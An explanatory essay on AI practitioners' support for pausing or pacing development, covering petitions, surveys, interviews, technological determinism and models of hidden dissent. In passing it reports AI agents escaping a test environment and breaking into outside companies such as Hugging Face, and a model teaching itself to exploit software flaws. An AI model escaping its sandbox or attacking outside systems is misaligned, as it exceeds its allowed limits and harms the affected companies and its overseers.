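# Why technologies keep advancing when many practitioners favour slowing down

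## From private opinion to organisational action

People who build a technology sometimes want to slow its advance or limit its use, while their employers press ahead. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which urged restraint in using the bombs. Within a month the United States had dropped two on Japan. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which requested the means to slow automated AI development, and their employers went on developing more capable models. The work depended on these people, yet their wishes seem to have had little effect on it. The reasons depend partly on what exactly they wanted and partly on how the opinions of technical staff reach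 an organisation's decisions.

### Practitioners, pauses and momentum

A practitioner is someone whose own work builds or directly advances the technology in question. This definition excludes many people who appear in debates about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), over 30,000 people signed, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who was not building such systems. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) cites a survey in which 59% of 2,407 paid online respondents in the United States supported the 2023 pause letters, but this survey of the public doesn't measure engineers' views. Even a list of signatories who are company employees only roughly identifies practitioners, since strategists and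 policy staff sign too.

A pause is a temporary stop to a defined activity, by one organisation or by many, and it matters which activity stops. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Smaller-scale training continued, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. A moratorium is a pause that a whole field or a government declares. The 2023 letter asked for something of that kind, but nobody declared it.

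Pacing means deliberately setting the speed of development, with or without a pause. In a post reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they must, rather than delaying for a fixed period. OpenAI used the word for its whole August slowdown. Fortune (2026) described the slowdown as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

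Institutional momentum is the tendency of an organised programme to continue because of its commitments, whatever its members now think. These commitments might be contracts, hardware already bought or a promised release date. The term draws partly on the work of the historian Thomas Hughes, who argued that technical systems become harder to redirect as they grow.

### Three different wishes

A practitioner who says "we should slow down" may want her own employer to stop, whatever its rivals do. She may want every developer to stop together, and oppose stopping alone. Or she may not want anyone to stop yet, but want the means to do so later, such as a way to detect others' training runs and an agreed trigger for stopping. What would satisfy her depends on which of these she wants.

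A researcher can want AI to slow down and still vote against a halt at her own company if she thinks that stopping alone would accomplish much less than a joint pause. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue this in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI systems that develop their own successors. They grant that a single lab could pause immediately, but think this would mainly change which company leads. If the least cautious developers caught up in the meantime, everyone might be less safe. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though this does not make it false.

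Such a researcher is willing to slow down provided that rivals do the same. Anthropic likewise expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. Some people want a joint stop now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, gives a technical reason for not waiting. The number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, so a fixed limit on computing power becomes less restrictive over time. After five years at that rate, the same computing budget would achieve what takes 243 times as much computing today. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equivalent to roughly two years' progress.

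The 2026 employees asked for less than this. They wanted the US government to support joint work with other countries on the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, arguing that industry and governments may later need more time and currently have no way to get it. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gave the practical reason for starting early. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quoted her as saying that a pacing strategy "cannot be improvised during a crisis". People who want the tools and people who want a halt disagree mainly about whether dangerous capabilities will appear gradually enough to give warning. If they will, it makes sense to build the tools and wait, but if they appear suddenly, nobody will know when to use the tools.

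News coverage made the request less clear. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, gave readers the impression that staff wanted AI slowed at once. On the same day, Fortune (2026) described a request for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary", which is much closer to the text. Still, some signers did want what the headline suggested. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", whereas John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. Both signatures count equally, so the total measures support for having the option, not how many signers wanted a stop in 2026. The request should be judged by whether anyone builds the tools, so a company that kept training that August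 was not defying it.

### Four steps from opinion to outcome

For a private view to change what an organisation does, practitioners have to hold it, enough of them have to voice it, and they have to persuade whoever holds decision rights, which are the recognised power to start, stop or redirect a programme rather than just advise on it. The decision then has to survive pressure from rivals, buyers and investors.

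At a hypothetical company with 1,000 practitioners, 600 privately want to delay the next model by six months. Criticising the schedule is awkward, so only 200 of them do it openly, and management sees the other 800 practitioners getting on with their work. Five executives decide the schedule. The objectors persuade two of them, and a third agrees on condition that the delay is only three months. The company announces a three-month delay. Five weeks later, a rival releases a stronger model, the largest customer points to the delivery date in its contract, and investors in the next funding round ask when they will see a product. The third executive withdraws support for the delay. The team works weekends to make up the lost weeks, and the model ships on the original date.

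In this example, 60% of practitioners favoured delay and nothing changed, even though nobody behaved strangely. More support might not have helped. If 800 people had favoured delay and one in three had still spoken up, management would have seen about 267 objectors, but the third executive would have faced the same rival and the same customer, so one executive's vote mattered more than 200 additional supporters. If each of the last three steps has an even chance of succeeding once the step before it has succeeded, a view that most practitioners hold will change the outcome one time in eight.

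The steps also fail for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help with another. An anonymous ballot would have shown management all 600 supporters, but it would not have changed the customer's contract.

In AI, people with the authority to act on this view already hold it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the 2026 statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. *Measuring the Machine* records a complaint that some of the main signers of the 2023 letters were executives who could have enacted a pause themselves. That complaint also applies to the 2026 statement. It is fair against anyone who wanted their own company to stop, but has less force against someone who wanted a joint stop, which no single executive can order. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured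 a slower pace in a public conversation at the 2026 World Economic Forum, and that both worried about whether an international agreement was feasible.

If those statements are sincere, the obstacle lies at the last step. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among AI developers that a slowdown may be needed but that no lab can risk slowing down alone, with roughly 40% of the US stock market tied to expectations about AI and American companies afraid of losing the lead to China. But a chief executive who promises to slow down if rivals do gives up nothing until they do, so the promise is weak evidence of what the executive would do then.

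Organisations can also slow down for reasons that have little to do with staff opinion, which makes the third step hard to observe. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training partly in response to rising concern among researchers. OpenAI attributed its August slowdown to two other causes. Its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in the company's safety policy. The dates support OpenAI's account for at least part of the slowdown. The company halted some research immediately after the break-in, which it disclosed a week before the employees published their statement, so the statement cannot have caused that first halt. Private worry inside the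 company may have contributed, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

### Technological determinism

Saying that an organisation can override its members implies that the programme might have stopped if other people had held the decision rights or the competition had been weaker. Technological determinism, by contrast, is the claim that technology develops by its own logic whatever people choose. If it is true, giving practitioners the decision rights would change little except who builds the technology and perhaps when.

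The economist Robert Heilbroner gave a classic argument for a fixed sequence of technologies in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He observed that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely advances in leaps, and that informed people can predict its general course decades ahead. He explained this pattern by two constraints: a society needs both the knowledge to build a technology and the industry to support it. James Watt's steam engine, for example, required someone able to bore an accurate iron cylinder. Heilbroner said his evidence fell short of proof, and he limited the claim to societies interested in developing such technology. His argument also concerns only the order in which technologies appear, so it implies that the steam-mill must follow the hand-mill but not how soon.

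*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that physical constraints and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilisation. Its three authors write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. Much of their evidence is simultaneous invention. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876, and Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. They also address two obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do a similar job, whereas nuclear weapons have no substitute and many countries built them. Human cloning, they say, would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive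 advantage, so its absence after one generation is weak evidence of restraint.

Simultaneous invention does show that stopping one inventor may achieve little. If Bell had given up, Gray would have had the telephone. But both men wanted to build one, so the example is hardly evidence against an agreement to stop among everyone able to build a technology. Barnett and colleagues also concede that bans and barriers can cause delay, which is all that a practitioner who wants two years to develop safeguards is asking for.

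There is also a record of restraint to compare with theirs. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which someone apparently had a large incentive to develop a technology and did not. One is geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, which the list values at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, points to many candidate cases, some with delays of decades or centuries. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a direct reply to the Mechanize essay, rejects total determinism and argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others.

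These cases refute the sweeping version of determinism. Barnett and colleagues also make a narrower claim, that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. The cases are weaker evidence against that claim, because geoengineering gives no country a fast lead over its rivals. The narrower claim is about competition, the same pressure that undid the invented company's delay. People can choose restraint, but they lose ground to those who do not. The idea that technology has a logic of its own does not settle whether agreements or laws can relieve that pressure, which depends on the case.

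### When practitioners are divided or mistaken

A technology may keep advancing because practitioners disagree with one another, rather than because something stopped their opinions from affecting the outcome. Barnett and colleagues work on AI and want it to go faster. The scientists of 1945 were also split. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, the chemist Farrington Daniels (1945) counted 150 votes on how to use the bomb, and the most popular of five options had 46%. Any decision would have gone against the first choice of more than half of the voters. A petition does not show such division because people who disagree with it do not sign it.

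The practitioners who want to slow down may also be wrong. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that criticised Anthropic's June essay, disputes the essay's underlying prediction that AI software improving itself will lead to an autonomous and all-powerful system. If the group is right, an executive who listened to worried staff, weighed their reasons and carried on would have made the better decision, even though outsiders would see a company that seemed to be ignoring its own experts.

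## How many AI practitioners want slower progress

In the most direct survey on the question, from October 2023, about a third of AI researchers preferred slower progress and slightly more preferred faster progress. Later evidence comes from people closer to the most advanced systems, but most of it is interviews and signatures, which don't yield percentages. None of it shows what share of staff at frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general AI models) favoured slowing down in 2026.

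### A question that takes rivals out of the picture

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. It asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Of the respondents, 35% preferred slower progress (30% "somewhat slower" and 5% "much slower"), 39% preferred faster progress (23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster"), and 27% chose the current speed.

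Because the question assumes equal effects, no rival can take the lead, and a researcher who would oppose stopping alone can still choose "slower". The 35% should therefore include people who would slow down only if rivals did the same, as well as people who would slow down regardless. Nearly two thirds of respondents did not choose slower progress even though nobody would have lost their position, so fear of rivals does not explain the lack of a majority for slowing down in this sample.

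There was no majority for faster progress either, though it had a four-point lead. Grace and colleagues put most questions to a random part of their sample, and several questions on the effects of AI went to between about 650 and 1,350 people. With that many answers, chance alone could produce a four-point gap. Large groups of researchers favoured each side, and more than a quarter were content with the speed at the time.

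The 35% figure also doesn't measure support for a pause. Someone who wanted a six-month halt might well have answered "somewhat slower", since the halt would take up a tenth of the five years in the question. But someone who opposed halts and wanted stricter testing, which happened to delay each model by a few weeks, might have given the same answer.

Many respondents worried about AI but didn't want it to slow down. In the same survey, 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Since only 35% preferred slower progress, at least roughly a third must have wanted more safety research without slower progress. About 38% gave at least a one-in-ten chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, yet 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A researcher who expects large benefits from AI and a small chance of disaster can easily support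 more safety research, because it doesn't postpone the benefits.

Critics have argued that the sample was too worried about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have leaned towards an alarmist view. Several of the survey's researchers work at AI Impacts, a group interested in the long-term risks of AI. However, Grace and colleagues paid respondents, limited what the invitation revealed about the topic, and found that most groups they compared responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so committed campaigners probably did not dominate the sample. If the critics are right, the true share who wanted slower progress was probably below 35%.

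### Disagreeing with "as quickly as possible"

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey from University College London. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Four in ten respondents disagreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), which leaves about three in ten who did neither.

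This result looks more favourable to slowing down than the 2023 one, at least partly because of the wording. People who want slower development should disagree with "as quickly as possible", but so should people who think the current speed is about right or who want to go only a little faster. The 40% therefore includes all three groups and is better read as a rough ceiling on the share who want to slow down. The item also doesn't specify what rivals would do. A respondent who feared China might agree with it reluctantly, even though she would welcome a joint slowdown.

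The majority looks even more cautious when a survey question doesn't mention speed. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that matches people at most tasks. Few researchers would object to an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and those who think the present speed achieves it can agree without wanting any change.

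The London team also asked respondents for their single greatest worry about AI. Of 3,718 answers, 1.6% concerned the speed of development, 1.0% the possibility that progress might stall, and 3.4% existential risk, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. These figures suggest that in mid-2024 few AI researchers thought of speed as the main problem. More than 1.6% may have been uncomfortable with the pace, since the question missed people who ranked that worry second or lower.

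The researchers' opinions on speed were tied to what they expected AI to become. Just over half (51%) thought AGI was inevitable. These researchers were more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry (5% against 1%). Someone who expects very powerful AI has more to hope for and to fear from it. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the team's first publication of the results, summarises the overall finding as "Researchers do not speak with one voice".

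### Opinions from before 2026

Both surveys are old by the standards of AI. As Tech Brew noted, the London team collected its responses before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were released. The 2023 respondents, in aggregate, gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. A researcher who thinks that is more than twenty years away has less reason to want a slowdown now than one who sees AI doing much of her job.

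By the summer of 2026, many AI practitioners wanted slower progress. Axios reported that Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. In July, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face.

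These events may have increased support for slowing down, but neither survey can show whether they did. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but asked about the preferred rate of progress only in 2023. The closest evidence of a trend is the share who wanted safety research to have a higher priority, which rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Most of that increase came before ChatGPT was released, and the question was not about speed.

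### People closer to the work

In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The other 23%, about 980 people, worked in industry or government, and only some of them can have been at frontier labs. To learn what people inside those labs think, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs, four had previously done so, and nine were academics.

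Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The same development worried the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* a year later. But the interviewees disagreed about "red lines", which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Nearly all the interviewees favoured transparency measures, such as making companies report how far they have automated their own research.

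Their objections to red lines were mostly practical. A limit has to be precise to be enforceable, but a precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. One frontier-lab researcher expected that checking compliance would be "a nightmare". Another thought that AI might start to automate AI research and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban triggered at that point would have given up progress for nothing. A former lab researcher worried that a limit might be set too early and block useful work, or too late to be of use. So even a researcher who ranks automated AI research among the worst dangers may reject a rule that would halt it, and it would be a mistake to count the twenty as supporters of a pause.

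Twenty out of 25 participants is also not evidence that 80% of AI researchers hold the same view. Field and colleagues found ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and seven by searching for papers that used phrases such as "intelligence explosion". People who write about a danger are more likely than their colleagues to think it is serious. Field and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not random, and they aimed to collect reasons rather than estimate proportions.

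The interviews give a reason to be careful about applying academic surveys to company staff. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. All the lab participants said the subject was regularly discussed at work. But it is hard to tell whether this difference should make lab staff more or less likely to favour slowing down. In the London survey, confidence in AGI was associated with both more alarm and more enthusiasm for rapid development, and both may be common at frontier labs.

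People in national security also work with advanced AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 specialists between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% of whom had worked for the US government or still did. Among those who answered both relevant questions, 61% put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they found acceptable. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, who heads the think tank behind the survey, write that respondents lean towards caution when balancing speed and safety.

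This survey, the most recent, suggests considerable unease among officials and former officials. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 took nearly the opposite position, that moving too slowly was riskier than deploying imperfectly aligned AI. But most of the respondents use, buy or oversee AI rather than build it, so they don't count as practitioners here. Someone who finds the risk unacceptable may also want better testing or firmer human control instead of slower development. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and so has a position on the subject, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong.

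### The 2026 statement

*Pacing the Frontier* asks only that the US support international work on tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signers made this request because leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems.

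The text sets no date or level of capability for slowing down, and it doesn't describe the tools. Among the signers, Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, wrote that "much more clarity" was needed about what the ability to pace AI meant, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. A vague request can attract people who would disagree about any specific version of it.

The statement had 1,134 signers on 28 July 2026, the day it appeared. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously. The total soon reached 1,171, and it had passed 1,200 by the next afternoon, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers...*. Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. Two days later, congressman Josh Gottheimer gave a figure of more than 1,300 in *STATEMENT: Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026). The increase of about 17% in the statement's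 first five days probably reflects the news spreading more than people changing their minds.

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the first day shows where the signers worked:

| Employer | Signers on 28 July 2026 | Share of all signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

These figures are shares of the list. The list contains no headcounts, so it can't show what share of each company signed. Anthropic's 533 signers would be a majority of a company of 1,000 people but only about a tenth of a company of 5,000. Many employees at Google and Meta have nothing to do with frontier AI, so a better comparison would be with the technical staff who work on advanced models. That comparison would have to exclude some signers, such as recruiters and sales staff.

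The signers' seniority is easier to establish. Besides the executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, they included Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, had signed by 2 August. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month and that it seemed prudent to be able to slow down. These people direct the work that the statement is about, so support for it extends beyond junior staff and outsiders.

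The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, which makes signatures from their employees harder to interpret. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her employer and her chief executive, which takes little courage and may even look good. By contrast, on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Only 62 people at Meta signed, but each of their signatures is probably better evidence of personal conviction than one from Anthropic. Critics also suspect the large companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. That motive would help explain the endorsements, but it is less plausible for an individual engineer.

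### Whether the signers wanted a pause

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that "they don't want a pause". He said they were uneasy about how the technology was advancing and wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. This evidence is second-hand, and Wildeford may mostly know signers who agree with him. The comments that 70 signers published on the first day provide a partial check.

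Several of them fit his description exactly. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but considered the option to slow down "a no-brainer". Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "potentially extreme" and thought it might never be necessary. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, warned that careless pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted people to plan it beforehand rather than improvise it in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

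David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Grace Atwood of Anthropic used the phrase "slow down" but explained that she meant moving effort into safety research, not reducing the pace of research and development.

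On a plain reading, only about half a dozen of the 70 comments clearly ask for a slowdown soon. Many more ask for the option to slow down, for international cooperation or for regulation. That supports Wildeford's general point, though he missed the minority who do want to slow down. But the commenters made up only 6% of the first day's signers, and people with strong or unusual opinions are more likely to comment. The other 94% only signed, which is compatible with any of these positions.

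### How the 2023 letter differed

The 2023 letter asked for far more than the 2026 statement, because it called for a six-month pause and the statement called only for the means to pause later. Anyone could sign the letter, whereas only employees of AI companies signed the statement.

The 2023 letter and the 2026 statement made different requests and were open to different signers, so the drop from 30,000 signers to about 1,300 is not good evidence that support for slowing down fell, or that the movement spread from outsiders to insiders. An engineer who refused to sign in 2023 could have signed in 2026 without changing her mind, since the later statement did not require her employer to stop. The 2026 statement does provide evidence about the companies that the 2023 letter could not. It shows that more than a thousand of their employees, including several of the most senior, publicly or anonymously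 supported preparing to slow down.

Grace and colleagues ran their survey seven months after the 2023 letter. By then the idea of slowing down had received a great deal of attention, so it was not new to respondents. In the survey, 5% wanted much slower progress.

### Signatures and percentages

A petition for slowing down would not count the 39% of researchers who preferred faster progress in 2023, or the 27% who liked the current speed. Someone who doesn't sign may disagree, dislike petitions, not have heard about this one, or be afraid to speak openly. The number of signers is therefore the minimum number of eligible people who support the exact text. It gives almost no indication of how many more supporters there are, or whether supporters outnumber opponents.

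On the other hand, a petition identifies its supporters. The survey respondents were anonymous, and a doctoral student's answer counted as much as that of someone who runs a training programme. The 2026 list shows who supported a specific sentence and what their responsibilities were, and anyone can ask them about it later. It also shows practitioners who else supports slowing down. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at different labs, and in China and the United States, all see that the others want to slow down too. Survey percentages can partly show this, but a signer can find a colleague or a competitor's head of research on the list.

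Surveys can give proportions because they include people who disagree. Their main weakness is that most people don't answer. Grace and colleagues heard from 15% of the researchers they contacted, so for every 1,000 people invited, 150 took part and about 52 preferred slower progress. The true share could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the other 850 agreed with them, to 90%, if all of them did.

Both extremes are very unlikely. For a majority of everyone invited to have preferred slower progress, about 53% of those who did not respond would have had to prefer it, compared with 35% of those who responded. An 18-point difference is possible, but Grace and colleagues looked for signs of response bias and found none large enough to affect their results much. Most AI researchers therefore probably did not prefer slower progress in October 2023.

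The London survey is more exposed to this problem. Its response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4,260 usable responses came from only 4.3% of the people invited. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and assume some self-selection, since people who answer a survey about AI's social effects are probably more interested in those effects than people who don't. The questionnaire was available only in English, and 8% of those who gave a country worked in China, one of the two countries whose practitioners matter most for any joint slowdown.

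The wording of a survey question can matter as much as who answers it. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could do every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, yet the forecast for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Since wording can change answers this much, a difference of a few percentage points on a question about speed should not carry much weight.

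### The missing survey

None of these studies asked a random sample of frontier-lab staff whether they would support a pause. The two large surveys reached mostly academics, before the events of 2026. The interviews included seven current lab employees. The 2026 statement did reach frontier-lab staff, but signing it meant endorsing a request for tools, and only those who signed were counted.

A survey of 400 randomly chosen employees would be accurate to within about five percentage points if they all answered, whereas a survey of thousands of volunteers could be less accurate. Researchers would have to ask separately about stopping alone, stopping together and having the means to stop later, because a single question about "slowing down" would combine all three. They would also need to ask whether respondents wanted to go faster. Only the companies have complete lists of their technical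 staff, so an outside researcher would need their help to draw the sample, and employees would have to trust that their managers would never see the answers.

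## Why private doubts stay private

An engineer who would vote for a slower pace in a secret ballot may still tell her manager that the schedule is fine. She may be protecting her job or her shares, or she may assume that nobody else on the team agrees with her. Either reason would help explain why practitioners' doubts seldom sway the people who make the decisions. But a colleague with no doubts would also say the schedule is fine, so a lack of objections is, on its own, poor evidence of hidden opposition.

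### Hidden opinions and misjudged colleagues

Preference falsification means publicly expressing a view other than one's private view because of social or material pressure. The economist Timur Kuran developed the idea to explain revolutions. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, treated the private view as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. For someone whose private position is x, he wrote the value of publicly taking position y as

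R(y) + N(y | x)

R stands for reputation, which depends on how many others publicly take the same side, because people on the same side support one another. N stands for integrity, which falls as y moves away from x, because most people dislike pretending. The formula leaves out the speaker's effect on the outcome, since one voice among thousands hardly changes it.

On this account, an engineer stays quiet as long as voicing her doubts would damage her standing enough to outweigh the discomfort of hiding them. If she expects more open critics, speaking would damage her standing less, so a weaker doubt is enough to make her speak. The first critics therefore tend to be the people with the strongest doubts or the least to lose, and managers can easily dismiss them as unrepresentative.

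Kuran's main evidence was that some revolutions surprised almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Hidden opposition explains that surprise well, but only in hindsight. An organisation with little open dissent may still have many secret critics, and nobody can tell without some measure of private opinion. When researchers have asked in confidence, they have sometimes found that many people hide their views. Econlib, an economics site, describes interviews with 1,452 students at two American universities, in which 88% said they had at some time pretended to be more progressive than they were. That figure includes students who pretended only once, so it doesn't show how often students do it.

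The social psychologist Floyd Allport introduced the concept of pluralistic ignorance, which *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) defines as a situation in which members of a group systematically misjudge one another's attitudes, feelings and private behaviour. In the version relevant here, most people share a doubt, but each wrongly believes that hers is unusual.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all attend a planning meeting and don't object to the schedule. Ana wants a delay and knows that most of her colleagues do too, but she says the plan is fine because her manager decides her bonus. Ben wants a delay, thinks he is the only one, and keeps quiet to avoid looking foolish. Chloe doesn't mind either way. A secret ballot would reveal what Ana and Ben want and confirm that Chloe is indifferent. Telling everyone the result might lead Ben to speak, but Ana already knows that most of her colleagues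 want a delay, and her manager would still decide her bonus.

To find people like Ben, researchers have to ask each person what she thinks and what she believes others think, as *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, explains. *I Want to but I Won't*, a study of paternity leave in Japan, points out that simply subtracting one answer from the other can mislead. An engineer who strongly favours delay and thinks her colleagues mildly favour it could get the same score as someone who mildly favours delay and thinks his colleagues oppose it, even though only he believes his colleagues disagree with him.

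The AI surveys and interviews described earlier did not make this comparison for frontier-lab staff. The limited evidence suggests that few of them think they are alone. All the lab researchers Field and colleagues interviewed said that their coworkers regularly discussed the automation of AI research, and people who hear their coworkers' views directly should misjudge them less. An anonymous Anthropic employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the debate inside the companies was whether AI would advance itself past human control "in two years or four". Staff may know much less about opinion at rival companies or in China.

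Correcting people's mistakes about what others think may not achieve much. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports that people in 11 countries underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views, by anywhere from 7.5% in Indonesia to 20.8% in Brazil. Telling them the true figure had almost no effect. They became slightly more willing to voice such views, but that may have been due to chance.

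### The threshold model

People who know one another's opinions may still wait for someone else to speak. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter assigned each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. He used a riot as his example but meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice whose consequences depend on how many others make it, such as joining a strike. He expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds for striking than tenured ones.

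In a hypothetical group of 100 employees, each will criticise the schedule only after a certain number of colleagues have. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 have spoken. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first critic would still speak, but nobody would join in because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people. That change would raise the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but would reduce the number of critics from 100 to one.

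In general, if r(t) is the proportion who have spoken by time t, and F(r) is the proportion whose threshold is r or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops when F(r) = r, meaning that everyone whose threshold has been met has already spoken. In the second group it stops at 1%.

Two groups with almost identical opinions can therefore behave in opposite ways. A manager who saw only the second group would conclude that it contained one malcontent and 99 contented employees. Granovetter warned against inferring what a group's members want from what the group does. This is just as risky with the first group, where someone who sees all 100 speak might think them all bold, although half of them waited for at least 50 others to speak first.

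Organisers can sometimes get more people to sign by offering anonymity. If one of the two people with threshold 2 would sign an anonymous letter after only one other person, the count reaches two, the other person with threshold 2 signs, and signing continues until there are 100 signatures. Organisers can also collect signatures privately and publish them together, so nobody has to be the first public critic.

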